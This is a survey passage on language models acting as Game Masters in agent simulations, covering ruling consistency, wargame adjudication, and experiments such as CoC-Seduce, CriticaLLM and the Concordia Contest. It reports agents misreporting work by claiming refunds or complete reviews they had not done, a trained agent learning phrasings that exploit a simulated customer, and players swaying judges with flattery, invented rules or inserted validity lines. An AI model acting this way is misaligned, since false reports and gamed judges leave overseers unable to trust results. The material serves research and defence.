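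These figures come from a single exercise, and from a company that Epstein founded and that runs such exercises for clients. The second runs were six weeks after the first, so updates to the models in between could explain part of the disagreement. The judges saw only the scenario, the action, the player's resources and their own earlier rulings, and they might have been more consistent if they had seen the full state of the game. Epstein also left the models' temperature at its default. An experimenter could lower it to make the rulings vary less.

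### The same total with different winners

The panel consisted of four models from different developers: Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6. Compared with the rigid formula, it changed the outcomes of 40 of the 378 actions. The number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, so 24 failures must have become successes and 16 successes must have become failures.

The lantern is an extreme case of this. Suppose the Game Master gives it to Ana in one run and to Ben in the next, although their attempts are exactly the same. Both runs end with one lantern sold for 8 coins, so a researcher who counts sales would see no difference. But in one run Ana has the lantern and 2 coins, and in the other she has 10 coins and a reason to resent Ben, so the agents' later actions will differ too.

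Changes in rulings that cancel out do little harm when researchers only want to know how many attempts succeed. But researchers who want to know which agents become rich or who ends up trusting whom need the individual outcomes to be reliable, and a stable success rate is weak evidence of that.

Epstein also checked whether the exercise's published findings would hold under a different judge. One finding was that the players adopted a condition on the release of future AI agents, which they did in all nine games under the formula. This finding depended on 190 of the rulings. It held in all nine games in every judge's first run, but in only eight when one judge ruled a second time. Another finding, that the next generation of AI agents took up their predecessors' work, depended on only 15 rulings. It held in six games under the formula and in all nine under the panel, and the count changed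 each time a judge ruled again.

Epstein therefore suggests counting how many rulings a conclusion rests on before arguing about the quality of the judge. This is good advice, but a conclusion that rests on few rulings can still be stable. A third finding rested on 11 rulings and never changed by more than one game. If an action is almost certain to succeed, different judges will agree on it even when nothing else supports the conclusion.

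The experiment probably understates how much outcomes would differ in a live simulation, where players' reactions to a changed outcome would add to the differences. In the experiment, the players followed a script, so a changed outcome couldn't affect what they did next. Epstein chose this design because otherwise nobody could tell whether a difference in the fifth turn came from the judge or from the players' reactions to the second turn.

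The judges didn't signal which rulings were shaky. Each of the four models on the panel could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings, and the lowest confidence any of them reported was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Disagreement within the panel didn't help identify shaky rulings either, because rulings on which the models were far apart were about as likely to differ from the formula's outcome as those on which they nearly agreed (a correlation of 0.02).

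Judges on a panel can also seem to disagree when they don't. On one action, a judge set the difficulty at 11 with a bonus of 3, and another set it at 17 with a bonus of 9. Either way, the player needed to roll an 8 or higher, a 65% chance. Epstein at first took the median of the difficulties and the median of the bonuses separately, which can produce a combination that no judge proposed. Epstein solved the problem by converting each ruling into a chance of success before taking the median. The two procedures gave different results for 307 of the 378 actions.

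These numbers don't measure whether the rulings were right. The exercise had no correct answers, and no human experts ruled on the same actions for comparison, although Epstein plans to have two wargamers do so for 40 of them. Low disagreement doesn't mean that rulings are accurate. A Game Master that rejected every purchase in the market would have a run-to-run disagreement of zero, as does the rigid formula, which accepts whatever chance the player states, however optimistic. High disagreement does indicate errors, because if a judge gives opposite outcomes for the same attempt on the same roll, at least one of the two rulings must be wrong.

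### The judge as the dominant player

Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *Adjudication* that adjudicators are the dominant players in a wargame, though wargamers treat them as impartial controllers who stand outside it. Adjudicators' rulings shape the situation that every player faces next, which gives them more influence than an ordinary player, who controls only one side.

According to Downes-Martin, the mistake does the most harm when a game explores a new kind of problem that people have little data on or experience with, such as a regional nuclear war. When a game teaches officers about familiar situations, people know roughly what should happen and can spot an odd ruling. Nobody can do that in an exploratory game, so people may mistake the adjudicator's assumptions for the players' discoveries. Simulations of AI agents are often exploratory in this sense.

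Downes-Martin also criticises games that treat the players' decisions as their main result. By Epstein's account, he thinks the reasoning behind the decisions is more worth keeping. This fits the evidence on consistency. If a ruling could easily have gone the other way, the decision that followed it might not recur, but the agent's reasons may still be informative.

A language model acting as Game Master has all the power that Downes-Martin describes, but that power is harder to notice. Players can ask a human umpire in the room about a strange ruling, whereas an agent receives the ruling as a plain fact in its observation. When the same model writes both the agents and the Game Master, the Game Master may also share the agents' assumptions about how the world works, so nothing in the log looks out of place.

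Wargamers have proposed several remedies. According to Epstein, Downes-Martin suggests treating adjudicators as players and analysing their behaviour along with everyone else's. This is easy in a simulation, because the experimenter can save the prompt, the ruling and the stated reasons for each attempt, and then look for patterns, such as whether the Game Master lets polite agents succeed more often.

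A 2004 report on wargame "pathologies" warns that events can break the game's rules when umpires lose track of their assumptions, and recommends writing down the major assumptions behind each ruling. A 2023 British Ministry of Defence handbook recommends rotating the adjudicators and comparing the results of several methods to see where they agree. For a language model, this could mean running the same simulation twice, with a different model as Game Master each time.

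*Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) reports the conclusions of a working group of experienced wargamers. The group wants adjudication to follow written rules and an independent board to review it along with the rest of the game. It would also bar the game's sponsor and other interested parties from adjudicating, because they may want a particular answer. A researcher who hopes for a certain result has a similar conflict of interest when writing the Game Master's instructions, so a colleague who doesn't know the hypothesis could write or check them.

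The same working group quotes three risk factors that the physicist David Goodstein found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud. The perpetrators thought they already knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and nobody in their field expected to reproduce an individual experiment exactly. The last factor clearly applies to simulations with a free judge. If every run comes out differently, researchers can easily keep the run that fits their expectations and find fault with the others, even without meaning to deceive. Deciding beforehand how many runs to do, and reporting all of them, removes most of the temptation.

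Written rules make rulings more consistent and easier to review, but Epstein also cites Downes-Martin's warning that methods which assume people already understand a situation prevent new insights. A table for haggling, for example, would produce the same prices every time, based on whatever its author believed about haggling. The semi-rigid method is a compromise in which a rule provides a stable starting point for ordinary attempts and the judge can still respond to unusual ones.

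Epstein recommends publishing a statement of how the judging worked that gives the method, the exact model and its settings, the share of outcomes that change in a second run, and the number of rulings behind each main conclusion. Most of this is already in the logs. The only new work is the second run, which took about one model call per action in Epstein's experiment.

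## Can agents talk the Game Master into a favourable ruling?

An agent sends its attempted action to the Game Master as text, which can also include claims about the world or about whether the action succeeded. In the market, Ana's agent might write "Ana offers the stallholder 6 coins for the lantern", or it might write "Ana, who has haggled all her life, easily gets the lantern for 6 coins". The agent should decide only what Ana offers. The world state determines whether she is an experienced haggler, and the Game Master decides how the stallholder responds. But the language model receives all of this in one sentence, and it may continue the story as if both claims were true.

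The way developers train language models probably makes this worse. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) list *sycophancy*, a tendency to please the user rather than be accurate, among five main obstacles to simulating people. They trace it to instruction-tuning, the stage of training that rewards answers people rate highly, and worry that it makes simulated people too agreeable. A Game Master built on the same kind of model presumably tends to please the agents in the same way.

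Language models that act as judges outside games have this weakness too. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to wrong solutions to maths problems, and all 14 models that graded them tended to give inflated marks.

### One action in four phrasings

*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a Game Master. In *Call of Cthulhu*, a role-playing game about investigating horrors, an action requires a dice roll when its outcome is uncertain and failure would matter. Routine actions succeed without a roll. The paper's benchmark, CoC-Seduce, tests whether a language model can tell which actions need a roll when the player's wording encourages it to skip one.

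Each sample has a description of the true situation and a player's statement. In one, rain has made the roof tiles slick, and the player wants to jump a wide gap to a balcony. Three language models wrote 5,376 samples, of which 4,608 required a dice roll and 768 were routine. Experienced players and referees reviewed the samples, a second referee independently checked all of them, and a third checked a random tenth. Twenty-two models then ruled on the samples, instructed to treat the description as objective reality.

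Every situation appears with four phrasings of the same action. The table shows how often the models skipped a required roll:

| Phrasing | Example | Average of 22 models | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "I try to climb the wall" | 3.63% | 8.33% | 2.69% | 0.87% |
| Claimed expertise | "As an expert, I easily scale the surface" | 9.58% | 19.01% | 5.21% | 0.87% |
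| Irrelevant reasoning | "Since the bricks have rough edges, I can climb up without difficulty" | 17.05% | 43.14% | 19.53% | 9.42% |
| Risk left out | "I quickly hop over the wall and succeed" | 6.78% | 14.32% | 6.08% | 3.30% |

Across all four phrasings, the models skipped 9.26% of the required rolls on average. They added an unnecessary roll to only 0.08% of the routine actions.

The models also skipped some rolls when the wording was plain, so persuasion doesn't explain all of the 9.26%. The effect of wording is the difference between the rows. Irrelevant reasoning added about 13 percentage points on average and 35 for GPT-5.4, while simply claiming success added only about 3.

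The figures may overstate how often players got their way. Chen, Shen and colleagues count every skipped roll as an unearned success, but their prompt also told the models to skip the roll if an action was impossible. The scored answer recorded only whether a roll was needed and for which skill, so it doesn't separate the two cases. On the wet roof, the player argues irrelevantly that "hydraulic friction" will carry the jump twice as far. A sensible judge might rule that the jump simply fails. That would still break the rule, since the situation called for a roll, but the player would have gained nothing. The models also gave short reasons for their rulings, which could show how often this happened.

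The result also depends on which model wrote the samples. The models failed on 17.00% of those by Gemini 3.5 Flash but only 2.11% of those by GPT-5.4. Gemini's situations were harder even in plain wording, so persuasiveness doesn't fully explain the gap. The 9.26% figure therefore may not carry over to other simulations.

### Do newer models resist better?

An experimenter who upgrades the Game Master's model can't assume that the new one will be harder to sway, because newer models in the test didn't consistently skip fewer required rolls. GPT-5 skipped 16.73% of them, GPT-5.4 skipped 21.20%, and GPT-5.5 skipped 8.38%. Claude Sonnet skipped 3.95% in version 4.5, 5.60% in version 4.6 and 3.61% in version 5, which came out in June 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest rate of all the models at 2.84%, while the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro skipped 12.33%.

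Reasoning before answering didn't clearly help either. The benchmark tested Qwen3-235B with and without extended reasoning, and the reasoning version skipped more rolls overall (12.70% against 9.96%). Chen, Shen and colleagues conclude that reasoning offers no consistent advantage. With plain wording, the reasoning version skipped 5.56% of rolls and the other version 0.09%. When the wording included irrelevant reasoning, the rate rose by 14 points for the reasoning version and 22 points for the other. The reasoning version therefore made more mistakes overall but was less affected by that kind of argument. This is only a hint, since it comes from a single pair of models.

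### Long games, haggling and learning

CoC-Seduce consists of single rulings, but a simulation can involve hundreds. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested longer games in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* They turned 100 film plots into interactive stories, each with a list of facts and plot rules. One language model narrated as Game Master, while another played a character who kept testing these limits, for example by accusing a suspect before there was any evidence. A run ended at the first contradiction or after 100 turns. The best narrator, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns without a contradiction in only 42% of runs.

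To see how much of this came from the pushing, the researchers also gave GPT-4o-mini, an older model, a cooperative player. Pushing made a large difference. Per 100 turns, the model contradicted established facts about 2.7 times with the pushy player and about 1.2 times with the cooperative one. Plot rules were broken about 1.2 times per 100 turns with the pushy player and 0.2 times with the cooperative one. The share of runs with a factual contradiction was similar, at 60% with the pushy player and 56% with the cooperative one, but the cooperative runs lasted about twice as long (46 turns on average instead of 22), which left more time for something to go wrong.

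Ma and colleagues partly blame the narrators' tendency to accommodate players, such as one who insists they took a key yesterday. That explanation fits CoC-Seduce, but a pushy player also attempts more difficult things, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of pushiness from that of difficulty.

CoC-Seduce also leaves out social skills such as persuasion and intimidation, because human referees disagree too much about them. This is a serious gap for simulations of social life. Wording shouldn't affect whether a character can climb a wall, but it can matter in haggling. When Ana tells the stallholder that he'll have to carry the lantern home if he doesn't sell it, she gives him a good reason to accept 6 coins, and the Game Master should take that into account when it writes his reply. If she adds "and he agrees at once", the Game Master should ignore it. The designer therefore has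 to separate words spoken to a character from words that only the Game Master reads.

The benchmark also doesn't cover agents that learn which phrasing works. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a similar case, in which researchers trained a customer-service agent by trial and error, with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customers. When they set the customers' temperature low, which made their replies more predictable, the agent earned higher rewards in training. Its score on retail tasks stayed high with these customers, but when GPT-4.1 played the customers instead, the score peaked about 600 to 700 steps into training and then fell sharply. The researchers infer from these scores, not from the phrasings themselves, that the agent had learned phrasings that drew hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. The customers weren't Game Masters, but an agent that trains for long against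 one Game Master could learn its weaknesses in the same way.

### Do agents do it without being told to?

The researchers asked for the persuasive statements in CoC-Seduce. No comparable study has counted how often agents in a social simulation oversell their attempts without being asked to, but there is evidence from agents doing ordinary work.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 customer-service tasks that agents had failed. In 616 of them (36%), the agent claimed in its last message to have done something it hadn't, such as issuing a refund. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files, without any pressure to lie. When the agents hadn't opened every file, they explicitly claimed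 a complete review in 52.8% of their reports. Grok-4.6 did this in about 10% of such cases and Claude Fable 5 in about 74%.

These agents were misreporting work they had already done, while an agent in a simulation describes something it is about to try. But the sentences look much the same, and they influence judges. Three of the models that Advani used as judges rated failed tasks 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to "completed", on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent's message claimed success than when it admitted failure.

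Agents in Concordia also tend to describe their attempts as if they had already succeeded, as in "Alex makes breakfast" or "Ana buys the lantern for 8 coins". This wording can influence the Game Master's ruling even when the agent isn't trying to persuade it.

### What it does to an experiment

Suppose two agents make the same attempts, each of which should succeed with probability *p* on a roll. If the Game Master skips the roll a fraction *s* of the time and lets the attempt succeed, the agent's success rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)*p*. With *p* at 50%, GPT-5.4 as Game Master and the skip rates from CoC-Seduce, an agent that writes plainly would succeed 54% of the time, and one that adds irrelevant reasoning 72%. A researcher would conclude that the second agent is far more capable, although the two differ only in style.

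The gap grows as the task gets harder, because skipping a roll helps an agent more when the roll would probably have failed. If *p* is 10%, the two agents succeed 17% and 49% of the time. These are upper estimates because they assume that every skipped roll means success.

Success rates also depend on which model is the Game Master. With Claude Sonnet 5 in the role and *p* at 50%, the same two agents would succeed 50% and 55% of the time. A comparison between AI systems would then partly measure how each one phrases its actions and how well that phrasing suits the Game Master. The same problem can arise when one model plays every agent. If Ben's character description calls him boastful, his agent may write more confident attempts and succeed more often, and the study may appear to show that boasting helps people succeed.

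### Remedies

One remedy is to extract the bare intent before ruling. A separate model call would turn "Ana, who has haggled all her life, easily gets the lantern for 6 coins" into "Ana offers 6 coins for the lantern", and the judge would receive only the second sentence. None of these studies tested this, but CoC-Seduce suggests how much it could help. The models skipped 11.1% of required rolls with the three persuasive phrasings and 3.6% with the plain one, which is close to what a perfect extractor would produce. In practice, the extracting model also reads the persuasive version and might keep some of it. It might also drop something important, such as an offer to add Ana's cloak to the 6 coins.

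In the closest real test, however, removing everything the agents had said made the best judge only slightly better at spotting false claims of success. Advani left the judges only the customers' requests and the software's output, and the best judge's score rose from 0.576 to 0.605, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges still had to work out what had really happened from long records, which were no easier to read without the agents' claims. A Game Master that receives a clear world state has an easier job.

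In *CriticaLLM*, Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026) tested a separate judge that screens each action before the Game Master receives it. They tried 11 tactics, including begging, flattery, invented rules and inserting a line that marks the action as valid. The judge usually rejected these attempts, though Llama 3.3 accepted them much more often than Gemma 2. All four models they used are now old. Nine experienced players also tried the system. Six found the checks easy or fairly easy to get around, and three thought their rejections were mostly unjustified. In one case, the judge rejected a player's attempt to shoot an arrow at a ghost because ghosts aren't physical. So a stricter judge can also block legitimate actions.

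Fixed action types remove the opportunity to persuade the Game Master. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), a Concordia simulation, agents choose from multiple-choice options, and the settlement audit used typed proposals. If the code passes on only the chosen option, every agent that picks it submits the same text. But agents can no longer propose actions that aren't on the list, such as Ana's offer to sweep the stall.

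Persuasive wording doesn't affect checks in code either, as long as their inputs don't come from the agent. *LOGIGEN* puts its business rules into a database that rejects any invalid change, however the agent words its request. But suppose Ana writes that she "pays the agreed price of 6 coins", and a language model extracts the 6 for the purse component. The code confirms that 6 is no more than the 10 coins in her purse and approves the sale, although nobody agreed to that price. The component should take the price from the stall's record.

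Epstein's rigid formula has a similar weakness, because the player supplies its inputs. If an agent claims a 90% chance of success and lists three reasons in favour and none against, it gets a difficulty of 3 and a bonus of 3, so it succeeds on any roll.

Hiding the agent's identity addresses a different bias. The judge that Berlaimont and colleagues built refused to let a female character explore a dungeon alone because she was "a girl", but let a male character do so. Replacing names and descriptions with neutral labels would probably have prevented this, though they didn't test it. Neutral labels would also hide skills that should affect the ruling, and an agent could still claim expertise when describing its action.

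An agent can also write other characters' actions into its own attempt, as Ana does when she adds that the stallholder agrees. In an example from *You Have Thirteen Hours in Which to Solve the Labyrinth* (2024), an AI Game Master corrected one player for doing this but did not correct another who had set the difficulty of a roll. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), Vedanta and Kumaraguru gave the Game Master in their Concordia government simulation a consent check to stop agents from forcing each other to act. They didn't measure how well the check worked, and they say they can't rule out that the way the Game Master resolved contested actions influenced their results.

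Designers can check whether any of these remedies works by testing the judge with paraphrases. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tests judges that grade answers by producing variants of one answer that differ in features such as apparent prestige or length, but not in quality, so any change in the score is a bias. CoC-Seduce applies the same idea to rulings. An experimenter can save the world state before a sample of attempts, write each attempt both plainly and persuasively, and compare the rulings. One pair proves little, since a judge may rule differently even on identical text. About 80 attempts in each phrasing would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as the average one between plain wording and irrelevant reasoning. The persuasive versions are best taken from the agents' own logs where possible, because an experimenter may invent phrasings that the agents don't use.

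## What can an experimenter control through a Game Master?

When a simulation has a Game Master, every attempt and every observation passes through it. That gives persuasive agents a single target, but it also gives the experimenter a single place to intervene. In the market, five kinds of intervention could look like this:

| Intervention | Example | What it could test |
|---|---|---|
| Change one rule | Buyers who want the same lantern draw tickets, where previously the first in the list won. | Whether Ana got rich because of her place in the list |
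| Inject an event | A cart brings a second lantern. | Whether Ana and Ben stop competing when there is enough for both |
| Alter one agent's information | Ben learns that Ana has 10 coins. | Whether he bargains differently |
| Fix the sequence of scenes | Everyone talks outside before anyone can buy. | Whether buyers agree on who gets what |
| Question agents between steps | The code asks Ana how much she trusts Ben. | Whether her opinion changes before her behaviour does |

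United Nations University's builder lists scenes, a questionnaire and the acting order among its Game Master settings.

To inject an event, the experimenter writes the event statement by hand instead of letting the Game Master derive it from an attempt. The rest of the loop still has to run. If the event is a cart arriving with a second lantern but nobody raises the stall's stock from 1 to 2, the code will keep blocking the second buyer's purchase. The experimenter also has to decide which agents see the cart arrive.

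An experimenter can make very small changes to what one agent knows. *Doing Things with Words* uses 40 short scenes, each in five versions. In one scene, a character asks "Can you open the window?", and the versions differ only in who knows that the handle is broken and whether the characters know what each other knows. If only the listener knows, the listener should explain the problem. If only the speaker knows, the listener should try to open the window. If both know, and each knows that the other does, the speaker is probably asking literally whether the window still opens.

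GPT-4o-mini often chose the wrong action in all five versions, and its accuracy followed no clear pattern. The researchers controlled what each agent knew but couldn't make the model use that knowledge. The Game Master had similar trouble. In one run, its event statement left out a character's belief, and the effect it then described didn't fit the scene.

People may change their behaviour after stating an opinion in a survey. An experimenter can avoid this problem when questioning agents between steps, because the code can keep the exchange out of their memory. In simulated discussions on a social network, Sarangi and colleagues compared agents that were reminded of their last reported belief with agents that were not. The reminded agents changed their beliefs less at each step (0.100 against 0.238 on average), and their beliefs ended up further apart. Questionnaire answers left in memory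 would presumably have a similar effect.

Because rulings vary from run to run, the experimenter needs many runs with the intervention and many without. It also helps if both versions share the same history up to the intervention. Concordia 2.0 supports checkpoints, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation, so an experimenter should be able to save the simulation just before the cart arrives and continue it repeatedly from there, with and without the cart.

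### One comparison from start to finish

Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, used Concordia to rebuild three classic psychology experiments. In the best known, from 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a dull task, then paid them to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. People paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than people paid $20. Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance* explains this by the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. On this account, $20 was enough to justify the lie but $1 wasn't, so the people paid $1 reduced the conflict by deciding that the task hadn't been so bad.

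The simulated version, with payments of $5 and $200, runs as a fixed sequence of scenes:

1. The agent spends some time in a place that suits its character, then arrives at the laboratory and signs consent forms.
2. An experimenter tells it to turn 48 pegs a quarter turn each, again and again, with one hand. It does this for five steps of two simulated minutes.
3. The experimenter returns, looking stressed, and asks for a favour. The code writes both the request and the agent's consent into the agent's memory.
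4. The agent talks to the next participant, Bob, played by the Game Master. Bob's instructions are to seem pleasantly surprised and to mention a friend who found the task boring.
5. At every step, the code asks four questions from the 1959 study, including how enjoyable the task was on a scale from −5 to +5. The agent doesn't remember being asked.

Only the inserted text in the third scene varies. It offers $5 or $200 or, in the control version, asks the agent, without offering payment, to tell Bob what it thought of the task. The pegs, Bob's instructions and the questions stay the same. Matyas and colleagues ran each version 50 times.

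Even so, the versions differ in more than the payment. The $5 text adds that the agent considers the amount very small, and the $200 text adds that the agent considers it very generous. The control version removes both the payment and the lie, so comparing the $5 and $200 versions is cleaner than comparing either with the control. Since the script includes the agent agreeing to lie, the experiment can't show whether more money makes agents more willing to do so.

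The researchers then kept the scenes the same and changed the agents. All of the agents used Gemma 2, an old, small model, but they reasoned in different ways before acting. The Festinger agent lists its attitudes and beliefs, looks for contradictions, and stores a thought that resolves any important contradiction. For example, an agent called Priya concluded that $5 was reasonable for a quick favour. The Aronson agent, named after the psychologist Elliot Aronson, reacts only to contradictions that threaten its view of itself as moral or competent. The Bem agent, named after Daryl Bem, works out what it thinks from what it has done, using March and Olsen's questions about person and situation, and doesn't look for contradictions. A fourth, minimal agent had none of these steps.

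The average enjoyment ratings were:

| Version | People in 1959 | Festinger | Aronson | Bem | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small payment | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Large payment | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
| Control | −0.45 | 0.22 | −0.81 | −0.46 | 0.40 |

All three theory-based agents rated the task more enjoyable after the small payment, as people had. The gap was 0.96 points for the Bem agent, 0.83 for Festinger and 0.38 for Aronson, each with a standard error of about 0.16. The minimal agent rated the task less enjoyable after the small payment, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

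The result is weaker on another of the four questions, whether the participant would like to take part in a similar experiment. People answered 1.20 after the small payment and −0.25 after the large one. The Festinger agent's answers differed by only 0.18, and the other two theory-based agents were slightly more willing to take part after the large payment. Matyas and colleagues follow earlier research in treating enjoyment as the main measure.

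### What the researchers had to adjust

In the second experiment, participants rated products, chose one of two to take home, and rated them again. People tend to like the chosen product more afterwards, especially if the choice was hard. In the third, some participants learned that they had to eat a dead earthworm and waited beside it for ten minutes. The experimenter then unexpectedly told them they could measure it instead. Other participants could choose between eating and measuring the worm from the start.

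| Result | People | Festinger | Aronson | Bem | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in rating after a hard choice | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| Rise in rating after an easy choice | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.29 | −0.50 | 0.02 |
| Ate the worm after expecting to have to | 80% | 60% | 78% | 86% | 0% |
| Ate the worm with a free choice throughout | 0% | 22% | 20% | 8% | 0% |

The theory-based agents again showed the human pattern, though between 8% and 22% of them ate a worm, which no person given a free choice had done.

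None of this worked at first. Agents treated the peg-turning as meditation or a test of concentration, so they weren't bored. Matyas and colleagues had the experimenter explain that the task wasn't a test of skill or focus, narrowed the question about the agent's next action, and inserted a memory of finding the task tedious. All three changes were necessary. Agents also helped the stressed experimenter out of kindness, regardless of the payment, until the researchers repeatedly drew attention to the money.

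In the product experiment, some agents preferred a wooden spoon to a smart speaker because they worried about surveillance or disapproved of consumerism. The researchers defined desirability as "net usefulness" and gave each agent a memory of having no ethical concerns about the study. In the worm experiment, agents objected on grounds of animal welfare or research ethics, and one complained that the study broke ethics review board rules. The objections arose partly because agents who started in a library tended to think of themselves as researchers. They stopped doing so when each could start somewhere that suited it.

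Another addition was a writing exercise about a personal value, which usually reduces attitude change in people. At first it increased attitude change in the agents, because it reminded them of principles that the experiments then violated. Once the other adjustments were in place and a suitable value, such as helpfulness, was fixed in advance, the exercise reduced attitude change in all three theory-based agents. For the Aronson agent, writing about values unrelated to the task also reduced it.

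Matyas and colleagues call this process *stabilisation* and consider it part of the method because it uncovers conditions missing from the original theories. For example, if a theory of dissonance holds only for bored, trusting participants, that condition should be part of the theory. But the researchers kept adjusting until the known effects appeared, so the match with human data doesn't independently confirm the theories. How far such control determines a finding is a problem beyond this study too. The results with the minimal agent do show that the scenes alone weren't enough to produce the effects. The researchers claim only that these mechanisms are sufficient to produce the patterns, and say the results still need testing with reworded prompts and with individual reasoning steps removed.

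### The Concordia Contest

An experimenter can also keep the world fixed and let other people supply the agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports a 2024 competition that did this. It tested agents in five *mixed-motive* situations, where the participants' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In one, workers can strike for higher wages. If enough of them join, everybody gains, but each is tempted to keep working and earning. In the others, friends choose a pub, fruit merchants haggle, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

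The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams entered a final agent. Every agent ran on the same 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, so teams could change only the code and prompts around it. Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new scenarios with different settings and unfamiliar partners. Some were *resident* scenarios, in which copies of the entered agent formed the majority, and others were *visitor* scenarios, in which the entered agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the others' habits.

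The Game Master decided the outcomes of agents' attempts, wrote their observations, and introduced events, such as a pub closing unexpectedly. A language model then converted the outcomes into scores. An agent's score therefore depended on both the Game Master's rulings and the language model's scoring, so persuasive wording could have raised it.

Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the worst possible result in each scenario, to 1, the best. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' simple "rational agent". Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. But with only 14 scenarios and eight skill labels, it is hard to tell whether those skills or other features of the scenarios made them difficult.

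Rankings depended heavily on which other agents were playing. In a final between the top five entries and the rational agent, the entry that had ranked first came last and the one that had ranked fourth won. Several teams also reported much higher scores in development than in the final tests, which Smith and colleagues take as a possible sign that the agents had been tailored to the public scenarios. Since everything ran on one small model, the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

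### Three aims, three ways to resolve an action

Vezhnevets and colleagues cite the contest as an example of one of three aims a simulation can have. They adapt the idea from an essay by the game designer Ron Edwards about what people want from role-playing games. An *Evaluationist* wants a fair test of AI systems, a *Dramatist* wants a good story, and a *Simulationist* wants a faithful model of the world. If Ana and Ben both offer 8 coins for the last lantern, each aim favours a different ruling:

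| Aim | What the ruling should achieve | Who might get the lantern |
|---|---|---|
| Fair evaluation | Give every system under test the same chances | The winner of a random draw, with the same tickets for each system |
| Good story | Lead to an interesting next scene | Ben, because Ana has promised the lantern to Cleo |
| Faithful model | Match what would probably happen in a real market | The stallholder's regular customer, if real stallholders favour regulars |

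For an evaluation, consistency matters more than realism, so fixed rules in code are usually the best choice. A storyteller wants flexible rulings and can tolerate a few inconsistencies. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that a Game Master could tell a villain about events planned for the third act while keeping the hero ignorant. Giving one side that kind of information in a contest between AI systems would be cheating.

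A faithful model needs rulings based on evidence about causes, even when the result is unfair or dull. That requirement can conflict with evaluation as much as with storytelling. Favouring regular customers may be realistic, but it would bias a comparison between the systems behind Ana and Ben. Choosing by lottery would be fair but unrealistic, because few stallholders do it.

Vezhnevets and colleagues conclude that the same library can serve all three aims but that a single scenario can't serve them equally well. The designer has to pick a main aim. Stating that aim in the Game Master's instructions probably helps, since a language model may otherwise drift towards the most dramatic outcome.

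### Recording and varying the settings separately

It can be hard to tell which part of a simulation produced a result. Sarangi and colleagues designed the EASE framework (environments, agents, simulation engine and evaluation metrics) to address this problem. A layer modelled on Concordia's Game Master sits between the environment and the agents, with separate settings for *observation formation* (what each agent sees) and *action resolution* (what happens when an agent acts). A study file records the question, the hypothesis, which setting changes and which stay fixed, and the measure that could prove the hypothesis wrong. The software also saves each run's configuration, random seeds and logs.

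In one case study, researchers tested whether agents on a simulated social network are more active when an algorithm picks the posts they see. With a limit of 12 actions per turn, the algorithm seemed to make no difference. Agents averaged 11.2 actions with posts in chronological order and 11.4 with the best algorithm, but both averages were close to the limit, which could have hidden an effect. When the researchers raised the limit to 20, the averages were 15.6 and 16.9, a statistically significant difference.

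However, the algorithm increased activity only among agents that were already implausibly active. Sixteen actions in response to ten posts is hardly realistic. When the researchers told the agents to behave realistically and to reason before acting, activity fell to about two actions per turn, and the algorithm's effect disappeared. With a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, the effect remained clear under a strict instruction to be realistic, but the agents still took 13 to 16 actions, and reasoning removed the effect there too.

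Another case study examined why agents' posts sound alike. GPT-4o wrote more varied posts than GPT-4o-mini. Richer character descriptions barely changed the agents' vocabulary but widened the range of opinions they expressed. How distinct the agents sounded from one another depended more on the instruction for choosing actions, such as whether to be careful or impulsive, than on the model.

The third case study isolates observation formation most clearly. It rebuilt an earlier simulation of *echo chambers*, in which agents read their neighbours' opinions on a network and update their own. Sarangi and colleagues kept the network and the agents, and changed only whose opinions each agent saw. *Polarisation* here is the variance of the agents' beliefs, which started at about 2.13:

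| Opinions each agent sees | Final polarisation | Final correlation with neighbours' beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to its own | 2.722 | 0.382 |
| Random | 2.431 | 0.447 |
| Opposed to its own | 1.796 | 0.412 |

Opposing views moderated the extremes and brought the whole population closer together than at the start. But agents still resembled their neighbours as much as before, so the clusters survived.

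The researchers then replaced the direct exchange of opinions with a Twitter-like site where agents could post, reply, repost and like. The echo chambers persisted, with a final polarisation of 2.990. This test is less precise because the new site changed what agents saw as well as what they could do. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Qwen3.5-4B on the same site affected the clusters more. Beliefs still spread apart, but the correlation between neighbours fell from 0.411 to −0.110, so the agents no longer formed echo chambers.

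## What changes when agents interact without a Game Master?

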